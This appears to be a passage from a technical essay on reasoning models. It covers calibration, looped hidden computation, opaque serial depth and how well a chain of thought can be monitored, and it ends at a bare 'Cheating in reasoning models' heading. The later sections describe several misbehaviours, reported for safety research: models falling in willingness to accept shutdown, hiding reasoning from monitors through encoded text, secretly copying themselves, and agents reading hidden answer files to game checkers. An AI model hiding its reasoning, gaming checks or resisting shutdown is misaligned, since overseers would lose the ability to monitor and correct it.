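| NonambigQA | All | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| NonambigQA | Direct steps only | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
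| NonambigQA | None | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.248 |

Reasoning hardly changed accuracy, but it made the probabilities much better. The benefit came mostly from the parts of the chain that considered other answers or went back on earlier steps. This makes sense, because a posterior compares one explanation with all the others, and an argument that mentions only one answer gives no idea of how strong the alternatives are. (The edited chains were not the model's own writing, which may have disturbed its confidence a little.)

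The last column shows that without reasoning, the model's confidence on NonambigQA was much less informative than a constant forecast, and with full reasoning it was only slightly more informative than a constant forecast.

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models at different points and found that calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. But adding the word "Wait" to make the models continue after they had finished did not reliably improve it further. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they saw three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

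Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess each statement's label, with a reasoning budget between zero and 24,576 tokens.

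Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, the standard error of each figure is about three points, so the early gain could be due to chance. Overconfidence rose more clearly, with the model's average rating going from 6% above the experts' without reasoning to 21.3% above with 384 tokens. On a second task, judging how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

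Yoon and colleagues compare a model's confidence in its own answers with whether those answers were right, while Lacombe and colleagues test how well a model judges the confidence of a panel of experts. A model may be well calibrated about its own answers and still overestimate the experts' certainty. Lacombe and colleagues' result also concerns a single model. In both studies, though, length alone doesn't improve calibration. Calibration can improve when the model considers real alternatives, but if it keeps finding support for its first answer, it may only become more confident.

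Letting Gemini search the web raised its accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3%, far more than any amount of reasoning did. A search can find evidence that the model has never seen, which extra reasoning can't supply. But some of the gain may be spurious, because the IPCC's reports are online and the search could have found the labels themselves.

### When longer reasoning does harm

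Most forecasts predict an outcome that depends on several measured factors, but neither study tests this kind of prediction. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes one such task, in which models had to predict the grades of 500 students from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor of actual grades (correlation 0.73).

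As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its grade predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Two other models also got consistently worse when the researchers asked for more reasoning, but one improved, and most of the rest showed no clear trend. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with known grades, every model made smaller errors, and for nearly all of them extra reasoning no longer reduced accuracy. Longer reasoning seems most risky when a model has no data to test its explanations against, because it can easily produce plausible ones about sleep and stress.

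Models fail in different ways on the other tasks. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less. Irrelevant evidence does not change a correct posterior, but a long chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunities to use it.

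When models answered logic puzzles with grids of up to 8 × 8 five times each, their longest answers were less accurate than their shortest. In the long answers, the models often tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made. This doesn't prove that the length caused the errors, since an attempt that has gone wrong may take longer to finish. The researchers also set the reasoning budget themselves, which is a better test of cause, but the results on these puzzles were mixed.

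Gema and colleagues designed or selected these tasks to expose failures, and they found that extra reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models also date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions about safety, including whether they would accept being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. These are statements, not actions, but they show that a safety test based on answers given after short reasoning may not predict the same model's answers after long reasoning.

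### Which gains could a single pass absorb?

Longer reasoning improves accuracy most on competition mathematics, where reaching the answer takes many dependent steps and people or programs can check the result. On trivia, the full chain of reasoning added only about three points of accuracy. A strict reasoning budget would therefore lower a general predictor's accuracy a lot on long derivations but only a little on recall questions, although its probabilities could get worse on both.

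A designer might try to recover these gains by training a fast network on the results of slow reasoning, which is a form of distillation. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, analyse how much time training can save when a checker can recognise a correct answer. With a checker, a solver with no training at all can find the answer by trying every possible program in a suitable order. Its running time is at most

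2^ℓ × T,

where T is the time that the best method for the task needs and ℓ is the length of that method in bits. For a method 40 bits long, the factor is about a trillion.

Training reduces this factor. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data and the solution share. Each shared bit halves the search, so if the data supply 30 of the 40 bits, the factor falls to about a thousand. They describe this kind of learning as amortizing the computation done at answer time. It can save a lot of time on problems that resemble earlier ones, but very little on unrelated problems.

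The theorem describes the best possible learner, which may be far from what gradient descent finds. It also concerns total running time, not how many steps have to happen in sequence, so a fixed number of layers still limits what a network can do on tasks like tracking the five cups.

Distillation often means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. Each token then takes less compute, but the smaller model still has to write the reasoning out. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained this way on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Without its chain of thought, it answered 69.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with a Brier score of 0.206. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base, did better, with 71.8% and 0.176, although it wrote some reasoning of its own. Learning to imitate the reasoning evidently did not give the distilled model the same benefits in a single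 pass.

A network can instead learn to match only the final result. The chess network learned from an engine's search this way, but it still failed on some positions that the search handled easily. An inference network could likewise learn from the final probabilities of a slower version that reasons at length. Epoch AI notes that models' ability to reason in one pass seems to be improving exponentially, but it doesn't attribute this to reinforcement learning and suspects that the improvement may require larger networks.

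Distillation also passes on the slow version's mistakes. If long reasoning has raised a probability from 0.6 to 0.8 without new evidence, a fast network trained to match the result will learn to output 0.8 immediately.

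## Does it matter whether the extra steps are written out or stay hidden?

Writing out intermediate text and looping the hidden state both give a network more sequential steps, but only writing leaves a record that people can read. Safety researchers use that record to oversee language models, and they would lose it if developers moved the extra steps into the hidden state.

### What looped language models gain

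Geiping and colleagues trained their looped language model, Huginn, on 800 billion tokens. They list several advantages of looping over written reasoning, including that it needs no special training data and can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Reasoning of that kind is also harder for people to follow.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a looped model trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work on Scientist AI, is a co-author. Ouro has a 1.4-billion-parameter version with 24 layers and a 2.6-billion-parameter version with 48. Both run all their layers four times per token. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced them to four because training became unstable.

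Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small component called the exit gate gives the probability of stopping there, given that the model hasn't already stopped. Suppose it gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The overall probability of stopping after loop 1 is then 0.2, after loop 2 it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and after loop 3 it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The remaining 0.16 goes to loop 4. In use, the model stops at the first loop where the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold set by the developer. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops after loop 2, because 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The network has learned which tokens get more hidden computation.

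The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of loops. MMLU tests general knowledge, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The reasoning version of Ouro also writes out a chain of thought.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B base model | MMLU, 2.6B base model | AIME 2024, 2.6B reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
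| 4 (as trained) | 67.5% | 74.6% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 39.0% |

The first row overstates the benefit of looping, because training with later loops always available does little to teach a model to finish its work in the first loop. The smaller Ouro also scored 82.4% on MATH-500, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model, but the two learned from different data, so the gap may not be due to looping alone.

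In a small controlled experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained networks to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing down any steps. On the longest expressions, with 24 operations, a three-layer network got 11.0% right in a single pass and 92.2% when it ran through its layers four times. A network with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation per answer as the looped one, got 34.8%. Looping did not help networks memorize facts, and they stored about two bits per parameter with or without it. Looping seems to help networks combine facts, which an inference network also has to do when a question depends on several pieces of evidence.

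Each additional loop improves accuracy less. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so going from 6 loops to 12 would add no more than going from 1 to 2. The gains from written reasoning follow a similar curve.

Accuracy can fall sharply when a model runs more loops than it was trained to use. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* reports that the smaller Ouro's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell 20.47% from its peak by the eighth loop. Experiments with four-digit addition suggest that the cause depends on where the network rescales its hidden state, which it does to keep the numbers manageable. In one arrangement, the state kept growing until accuracy collapsed, while in the other it stayed bounded but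 settled on states that gave wrong answers. The proposed remedy, which penalizes loops that magnify small disturbances, reduced the drop to 8.26% and raised the peak by 4.01%.

Training a model for more loops doesn't always help either. *LoopCoder-v2* compares four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, each trained and tested with the same number of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults, the scores were 43.0% with one pass, 64.4% with two loops, 27.6% with three and 22.4% with four. The researchers attribute the drop after two loops to a shortcut that runs the loops in parallel. Each token receives the previous loop's hidden state from its neighbour instead of its own, and the harm from this mismatch stays about the same while the benefit of each loop shrinks. Ouro doesn't use this shortcut and improved with a third loop, so the limit of two may be specific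 to LoopCoder-v2's design.

Written reasoning still helps models that use loops. Training the two-loop model to write out its reasoning as well raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 35.4% to 62.3%. A developer who wants the best performance will probably use both, and the model will then do more hidden work between written tokens.

### Adding loops to a finished predictor

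Decision models such as Jev are close to inference networks, since both return probabilities after a single pass. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026), the researchers took six existing models and fine-tuned them to run roughly the middle third of their layers up to four times. The update is

h ← h + (G(h) − h)/K,

where h is the hidden state, G is the repeated block of layers and K is the number of passes. Each pass moves the state only a fraction 1/K of the way towards the block's output. More passes therefore trace the same path in smaller steps instead of going further along it.

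The spatial stories in the training data had at most five statements, such as a description of where one object lies relative to another. The table compares results on stories with six to ten statements with those of the same models trained for a single pass.

| Model | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, four passes | Brier score, one pass | Brier score, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von (0.4 billion parameters) | 70.6% | 85.7% | 0.404 | 0.198 |
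| Ettin-1B | 80.2% | 90.7% | 0.292 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.7% | 60.2% | 0.532 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% | 72.1% | 0.507 | 0.393 |

(These Brier scores add up the squared errors over all the answers, so they run from 0 to 2.)

On held-out questions like those in training, Von's accuracy rose only from 92.8% to 93.9%. Extra passes helped most when the answer depended on a longer chain of inferences than the model was trained on. Looping a single-pass model without retraining it did not close the gap.

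Earlier attempts to add loops to trained models found no gain. Berghaus and colleagues did find one, and they attribute the difference partly to the update rule. A developer can fine-tune a trained predictor to make more than one pass and get better probabilities on long problems, without the network writing out any steps.

### Measuring the hidden steps

Counting layers roughly measures how much hidden sequential work a network can do, but what counts as a layer differs between designs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure based on circuit depth. It treats the computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and marks the points where the circuit produces something people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable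 point, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would make almost any computation look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, including the circuit formed by the network's own operations. The main rule for counting depth is that adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

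Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and replaces negative results with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the next layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and removes negative values (1 step). The output takes 1 step to multiply and 2 to add. The bound is

2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

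For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These bounds are for the longest input each model accepts, though doubling the input adds only 20 steps for the largest model. An automatic calculator that the researchers released gives bounds about 28% higher because it misses some ways to merge operations.

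They also worked out how depth grows in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the hidden state and C the number of steps in a hidden chain of thought.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that passes hidden states from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
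| Transformer that reasons by feeding its hidden state back as the next input | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly, if every draft is readable | The depth of one pass |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No fixed limit |

In an ordinary transformer, a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long without increasing the depth of hidden computation, because each step passes its result to the next as a written token. If the steps pass on hidden states instead, each one adds another full pass through the model to that depth.

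### What counts as readable

All these values depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest checking whether people can use the output to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training optimized the output to do.

Redwood Research developed the latter idea into a standard. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as interrupting the hidden path only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Developers also can't add outputs that have no such meaning, train the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data, or send training gradients back through them. Under these rules, neither hidden states fed back as input nor chains of thought made of newly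 invented symbols interrupt the hidden path.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is within the rules, even if the text becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a developer could calculate a design's depth before training it, but a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow the finished model's reasoning.

Their worked example is again Gemma 3 1B. Most of its layers look back over only 512 tokens, and each of these 22 layers takes at most 73 steps. The other four look back over the whole input and take 79 each, and choosing the token takes 32 more. The total is

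22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

This is less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues allow each step to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several operations can fit into one step. Depths calculated under different rules therefore aren't directly comparable.

For a standard transformer, a good approximation is

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the size of the hidden state, S is the input length and both logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Doubling the size of the hidden state adds only four steps per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

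In openly released models, hidden depth has grown slowly in recent years, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. Doubling the depth would take 16 times as many of these parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% per year, doubling every three to four years. They found no open model whose written chain of thought exceeded 17,000 steps.

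The measure can overstate depth. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers accounts for 12,200 steps of depth, although it has no learned weights and couldn't carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### How loops multiply hidden depth

If a model runs L layers k times before each token, its hidden path is k × L layers long. For the smaller Ouro, that is 4 × 24 = 96 layers. When it writes 1,000 tokens, it runs 96,000 layers in sequence, with a readable token after every 96. If it passed its hidden state forward for 1,000 steps instead of writing, it would run all 96,000 layers without producing a readable token.

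Each hidden step could also carry much more information than a written one. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token conveys at most 18 bits. The model's hidden state for one token has 1,152 16-bit numbers, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much.

Four loops multiply hidden depth by four, an increase that would take about seven years at a growth rate of 22% per year. Stacking layers can add the same hidden depth as looping them. Von has 28 layers, and running nine of them four times gives a depth of 28 + 3 × 9 = 55, the same as a network with 55 separate layers. A designer who wants to limit hidden work should therefore limit the total number of layers run between readable outputs, whether or not they are looped.

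One way of saving memory undermines this count. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them. In the ordinary looped design, each loop reads only what the same loop stored. If early loops can read what late loops stored, information can pass from one token's last loop to the next token's first loop without going through text. Sheffield and colleagues warn that hidden depth then grows with the number of tokens.

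Zhu and colleagues tested a shortcut of this kind by keeping only the last loop's stored results while Ouro generated text. This cut the memory needed for those results to a quarter and barely changed Ouro's score on grade-school mathematics (78.85% instead of 78.92%). By a simple count, each token can then add three loops, or 72 layers, to a hidden path in the smaller model. Ouro had not learned to use this path in training, so the immediate danger is probably small, but a model trained with the shortcut might learn to use it.

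### Must long reasoning appear in the text?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) makes the case for reading a model's chain of thought. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it, a transformer can pass results from its last layers back to its first layers only by writing tokens. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, some of the reasoning has to go through the text.

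Sheffield and colleagues consider tasks such as secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company, which would probably take many rounds of planning and revision. They hope that models that can take only a few hidden steps in a row could not do such tasks without writing about them.

Experiments give the claim some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which researchers gave models tasks that they could do only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would help the models hide what they were doing from a monitor. The models had trouble evading the monitor while doing the task well. Filler experiments by He and colleagues likewise show that models can depend heavily on their written steps.

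But a model can use text to carry out a computation without the text showing a reader what that computation is. Suppose a model tracks the five cups from the earlier example by writing the names of five dishes in place of the colours. The text looks like a series of lunch menus, but the model still performs one step per swap, and its opaque serial depth is the same as when it writes the colours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle hide reasoning in text in ways that nobody can detect, and they expect that training a model to do so would eventually work.

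Sheffield and colleagues would count this text as readable unless developers directly trained the model to use such a code. For this reason, they see their measure as a supplement to tests of the finished model.

A harmful influence on an answer may also take so little computation that the network doesn't need to write out any steps. Nudging a forecast from 0.3 to 0.4, unlike planning months ahead, easily fits within the hidden computation for a single token. The network can then write a sensible argument that concludes with 0.4.

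### Testing whether the text can be trusted

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect some property of the model's behaviour. A chain can be monitorable for one purpose without fully explaining the answer. For example, if it mentions an attempt to cheat, a monitor can catch the attempt even if the rest of the text is incomplete.

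Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three kinds of monitorability test. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt in some cases, and a monitor has to tell from the chain of thought whether they did. In a process test, the monitor has to identify which steps the model used to solve a problem, and in an outcome test it has to predict some property of the answer. In an intervention test of a forecasting system, researchers could mention the user's preferred outcome in half of the prompts. If the forecasts shift but the monitor can't tell which prompts contained the hint, the written reasoning leaves out something that affects the forecasts.

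Paraphrasing can test for hidden codes in a model's reasoning. If the model relies on information concealed in the exact wording, rewording the text should make it perform worse. The evidence so far is mixed. Sheffield and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed expressions of doubt. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where a base model trained on reworded reasoning did about as well as one trained on the original text. Neither result suggests that models depend heavily on a secret code. But paraphrasing can't detect a misleading argument, because the reworded version keeps the same meaning.

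Hidden reasoning is much harder to test in these ways. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's loops leave a more faithful record than written reasoning, because their intermediate results agree better with the final answer. Even if the record is more faithful, a series of provisional answers doesn't show why the network switched from one to another.

Training every loop to give a usable answer could also hurt performance. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained small looped networks to find routes, allowing information to travel only one connection per loop. Accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect once there were enough loops to cover the route. But when training also corrected the answer at every intermediate loop, networks with hidden states of at least 256 numbers consistently did worse on routes longer than those in training.

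Written reasoning can become less useful too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think greater hidden depth could have contributed, but OpenAI's chief scientist says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Changes in training could reduce monitorability without changing depth, for example if developers keep adjusting a model until a monitor stops finding problems in its reasoning.

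There is therefore a convincing case that models must do long serial work in text, but a much weaker one that readers will learn from the text what that work is. Written steps still seem preferable to hidden ones, because a model can conceal a long plan in text only by encoding it or disguising its purpose, whereas a model with enough hidden depth can leave the plan out of the text.

When a system outputs probabilities, its written argument can also mislead by omission, even if it contains no false statement or secret code. If the argument gives five sound reasons to expect an outcome and leaves out three equally good reasons against it, a reader can check every step and still accept a probability that is too high.

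## Does the risk come from extra compute or from the training that teaches its use?

A model may leave half the evidence out of an argument by accident, or because training rewarded such arguments. It is hard to tell which with reasoning models, because they combine two changes that a developer could make separately. They take many more steps per answer, and their developers train them with outcome reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the result its reasoning reaches.

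| | No outcome reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| One pass or few steps | The chess network, the black-hole network | The Sokoban ResNet |
| Many steps | AlphaFold with recycling, Ouro's base models | o1, DeepSeek R1, the looped Sokoban player |

The game-playing networks show that extra compute and the training that teaches its use both matter. The chess network learned to look ahead without any reward. Two Sokoban networks learned from rewards, but only the looped one could walk in circles to gain computing time.

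Distilled models are hard to place in the table. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned by imitating the reasoning of a model trained with outcome rewards, so it may have picked up behaviors that those rewards produced.

Outcome reinforcement learning maximizes

J = Σ p(z | x) R(z),

where x is the question, z is a chain of thought, p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and R(z) is the reward for where it ends up. A sound derivation and a lucky guess earn the same if they reach the same result. Several other methods also produce useful reasoning, but they choose among chains differently.

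### Sampling chains from a posterior

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat a chain of thought as a hidden link between a question and its answer. (Yoshua Bengio is a co-author.) A language model can calculate the probability p(x, z, y) of a text that consists of a question x, a chain z and an answer y. The posterior of the chain is then

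p(z | x, y) = p(x, z, y) / Σ p(x, z′, y),

where the sum covers every possible chain z′. Nobody can compute that sum, so Hu and colleagues train a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to write each chain with a probability q(z) proportional to p(x, z, y). The training penalty is

(log [q(z₁) / p(x, z₁, y)] − log [q(z₂) / p(x, z₂, y)])²,

added up over pairs z₁ and z₂, which are the same chain cut off at two different points. It reaches zero when q is the same multiple of p everywhere.

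Suppose three chains lead to the answer, with joint probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A perfectly trained GFlowNet writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model trained with reinforcement learning to maximize the joint probability would always write the first.

When Hu and colleagues asked a language model for integers drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, its choices were badly skewed. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left the skew, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training nearly eliminated the skew, reducing the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

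They also trained a model with 6 billion parameters to add and subtract with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time. The training data had 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers only, all with three or four numbers.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
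| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found chains that earned high rewards without using the calculator correctly. The language model that supplied the rewards couldn't distinguish good chains from bad ones, and PPO exploited its scoring errors by maximizing the reward. The experiment shows that sampling can work better than maximizing when the scorer is faulty, but it doesn't show how PPO would have done with an exact check of the answers.

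Once trained, the GFlowNet can generate its reasoning chains from the question alone. *Proof Flow* (2024), which applies the method to formal proofs, describes this as replacing Monte Carlo sampling at answer time with computation during training. This is also amortized inference, but the network produces reasoning instead of a probability.

### Averaging over chains during training

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, also start from questions with known answers. Their method, TRICE, maximizes the average over all questions of

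log Σ p(z | x) p(y | z, x),

which is the log-probability of the correct answer y, counting every chain that could lead to it. TRICE keeps one chain in memory for each question. At each step, the model writes a new chain, which replaces the old one if it reaches the correct answer. Training then makes the stored chains more likely.

TRICE is similar to outcome reinforcement learning. If each chain leads to one definite answer and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, outcome reinforcement learning maximizes J, the probability of the correct answer, and TRICE maximizes log J. But outcome reinforcement learning gives less weight to hard questions. The slope of J is J times the slope of log J, so relative to TRICE, outcome rewards give a question that the model gets right 1% of the time a fiftieth of the weight of one that it gets right half the time.

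The logarithm matters more when answers are uncertain. Suppose that 70% of a group of questions that look alike have the answer yes, and that the model says yes with probability q. The expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest if the model always says yes. The average log-probability is highest at q = 0.7, the correct posterior, as in the lawn example. A developer could get the same result from reinforcement learning by having the model state a probability and rewarding it with log q or log(1 − q), depending on the outcome.

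Phan and colleagues didn't test a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The closest method they compared with TRICE was the earlier STaR, which trains on reasoning chains that reached the right answer and whose derivation approximates reinforcement learning. On grade-school mathematics problems, TRICE got 74.7% right and STaR 53.5%. STaR also reused old chains for many training steps, so the weighting of hard questions doesn't explain the whole gap. A simpler way of sampling from the same posterior as TRICE, which writes four chains per question and learns from the correct ones, scored slightly higher, at 77.9%. On 27 other reasoning tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8%, the simpler method 64.6% and STaR 62.0%.

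Posterior-based training can also produce misleading reasoning. Phan and colleagues tried another method, in which a second model was given the correct answer and learned to write chains of reasoning leading to it. In one run, this model wrote the same kind of reasoning as before and then added the correct answer, even when the reasoning led to a different one. In other runs, the chains shrank until they were empty.

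### Sharpening a base model

A third approach needs no training or answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and draw whole responses with probability proportional to

p(z)^α,

where p(z) is the model's own probability for a response and α is greater than 1. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/α, but for whole responses instead of single tokens. They use α = 4.

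Suppose one response starts with "A" and has probability 0.4, while two others start with "B" and have probability 0.3 each. Lowering the temperature token by token gives the first token a weight of 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so A is sampled only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole responses gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A is sampled 61% of the time, because the most likely complete response starts with A.

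The sampler is a form of MCMC. It picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version z′ in place of z with probability

min{1, [p(z′)^α q(z | z′)] / [p(z)^α q(z′ | z)]},

where q(z′ | z) is the probability of proposing z′ from z. The table compares this with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained the same models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

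| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, sharpened sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature of single tokens, which needs no outcome reward and almost no extra compute, achieved 67%. (The last row says little about reinforcement learning in general, because that GRPO run barely improved Phi-3.5-mini even on mathematics.)

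Final responses on MATH-500 averaged 600 tokens for the base model, 671 with GRPO, and 679 with sharpened sampling. GRPO raised accuracy a lot without making the reasoning much longer. Sharpened sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, counting the drafts it discarded. Among later versions of sharpened sampling, *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cuts the delay more than tenfold.

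It is less clear that these samplers work for the stated reason. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers don't converge to p^α with realistic amounts of compute. On MATH-500, Power-SMC raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 70.6%, but a cruder search reached 70.0%. That search generated 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, continued only from copies of the four most likely.

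Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match p^α more closely. This worked well for one model, but another began giving very short responses, which have high probability because they contain few tokens. Likelihood is an imperfect score, so optimizing it harder can make answers worse, as can happen with the learned scorers in best-of-N.

They also show that p^α is the exact optimum of a reinforcement learning problem. The earlier formula for trading a reward r against KL divergence is p · e^(r/β) here, and setting r = β(α − 1) log p turns it into p · p^(α − 1), or p^α. Sharpened sampling therefore optimizes an objective, but that objective is an explicit formula applied to the base model's probabilities and does not depend on whether the answer is right.

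Sharpening distorts probabilities, as lowering the temperature does, so an inference network would need to sample chains at α = 1 and average their answers.

*Scalable Power Sampling* argues that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning that the base model could already produce. If so, a developer could avoid outcome rewards without losing much accuracy. Karan and Du's results support this for models with a few billion parameters and responses of up to 3,072 tokens. They don't cover models like o1, whose training seems to teach them to make good use of much longer chains of thought.

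### A right answer and a useful consequence

A reward for correct answers is much less worrying if the answer was settled before the model wrote anything. For example, if the question is whether a certain bank failed in 2008, no forecast can change what happened, so training can't reward the model for influencing it.

A published forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.9 after a warning and 0.3 after a reassuring forecast. If the model receives a reward of 1 for each correct forecast and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.9 for warning and 0.7 for reassuring. Training on these rewards therefore favours the warning, even though it makes the bank more likely to fail.

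Rewarding calibrated probabilities doesn't remove the incentive to influence outcomes. A model that warns customers and states a calibrated 0.9 has an average −log q penalty of 0.33, while one that reassures them and states a calibrated 0.3 has a penalty of 0.61, so warning them scores better. The risk depends on whether training gives the model credit for outcomes that its own answers influenced, which Bengio and colleagues' proposed training rules out.

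Agents fall between these two cases. They learn by acting in a test environment, such as a computer with files and programs, and a checker scores the result. The task is fixed, but the agent may be able to change the checker or find its answers. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time and reading a hidden answer file always succeeds, outcome training favours reading the file. An agent can learn to do this without ever affecting anything outside the test.

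### Cheating in reasoning models

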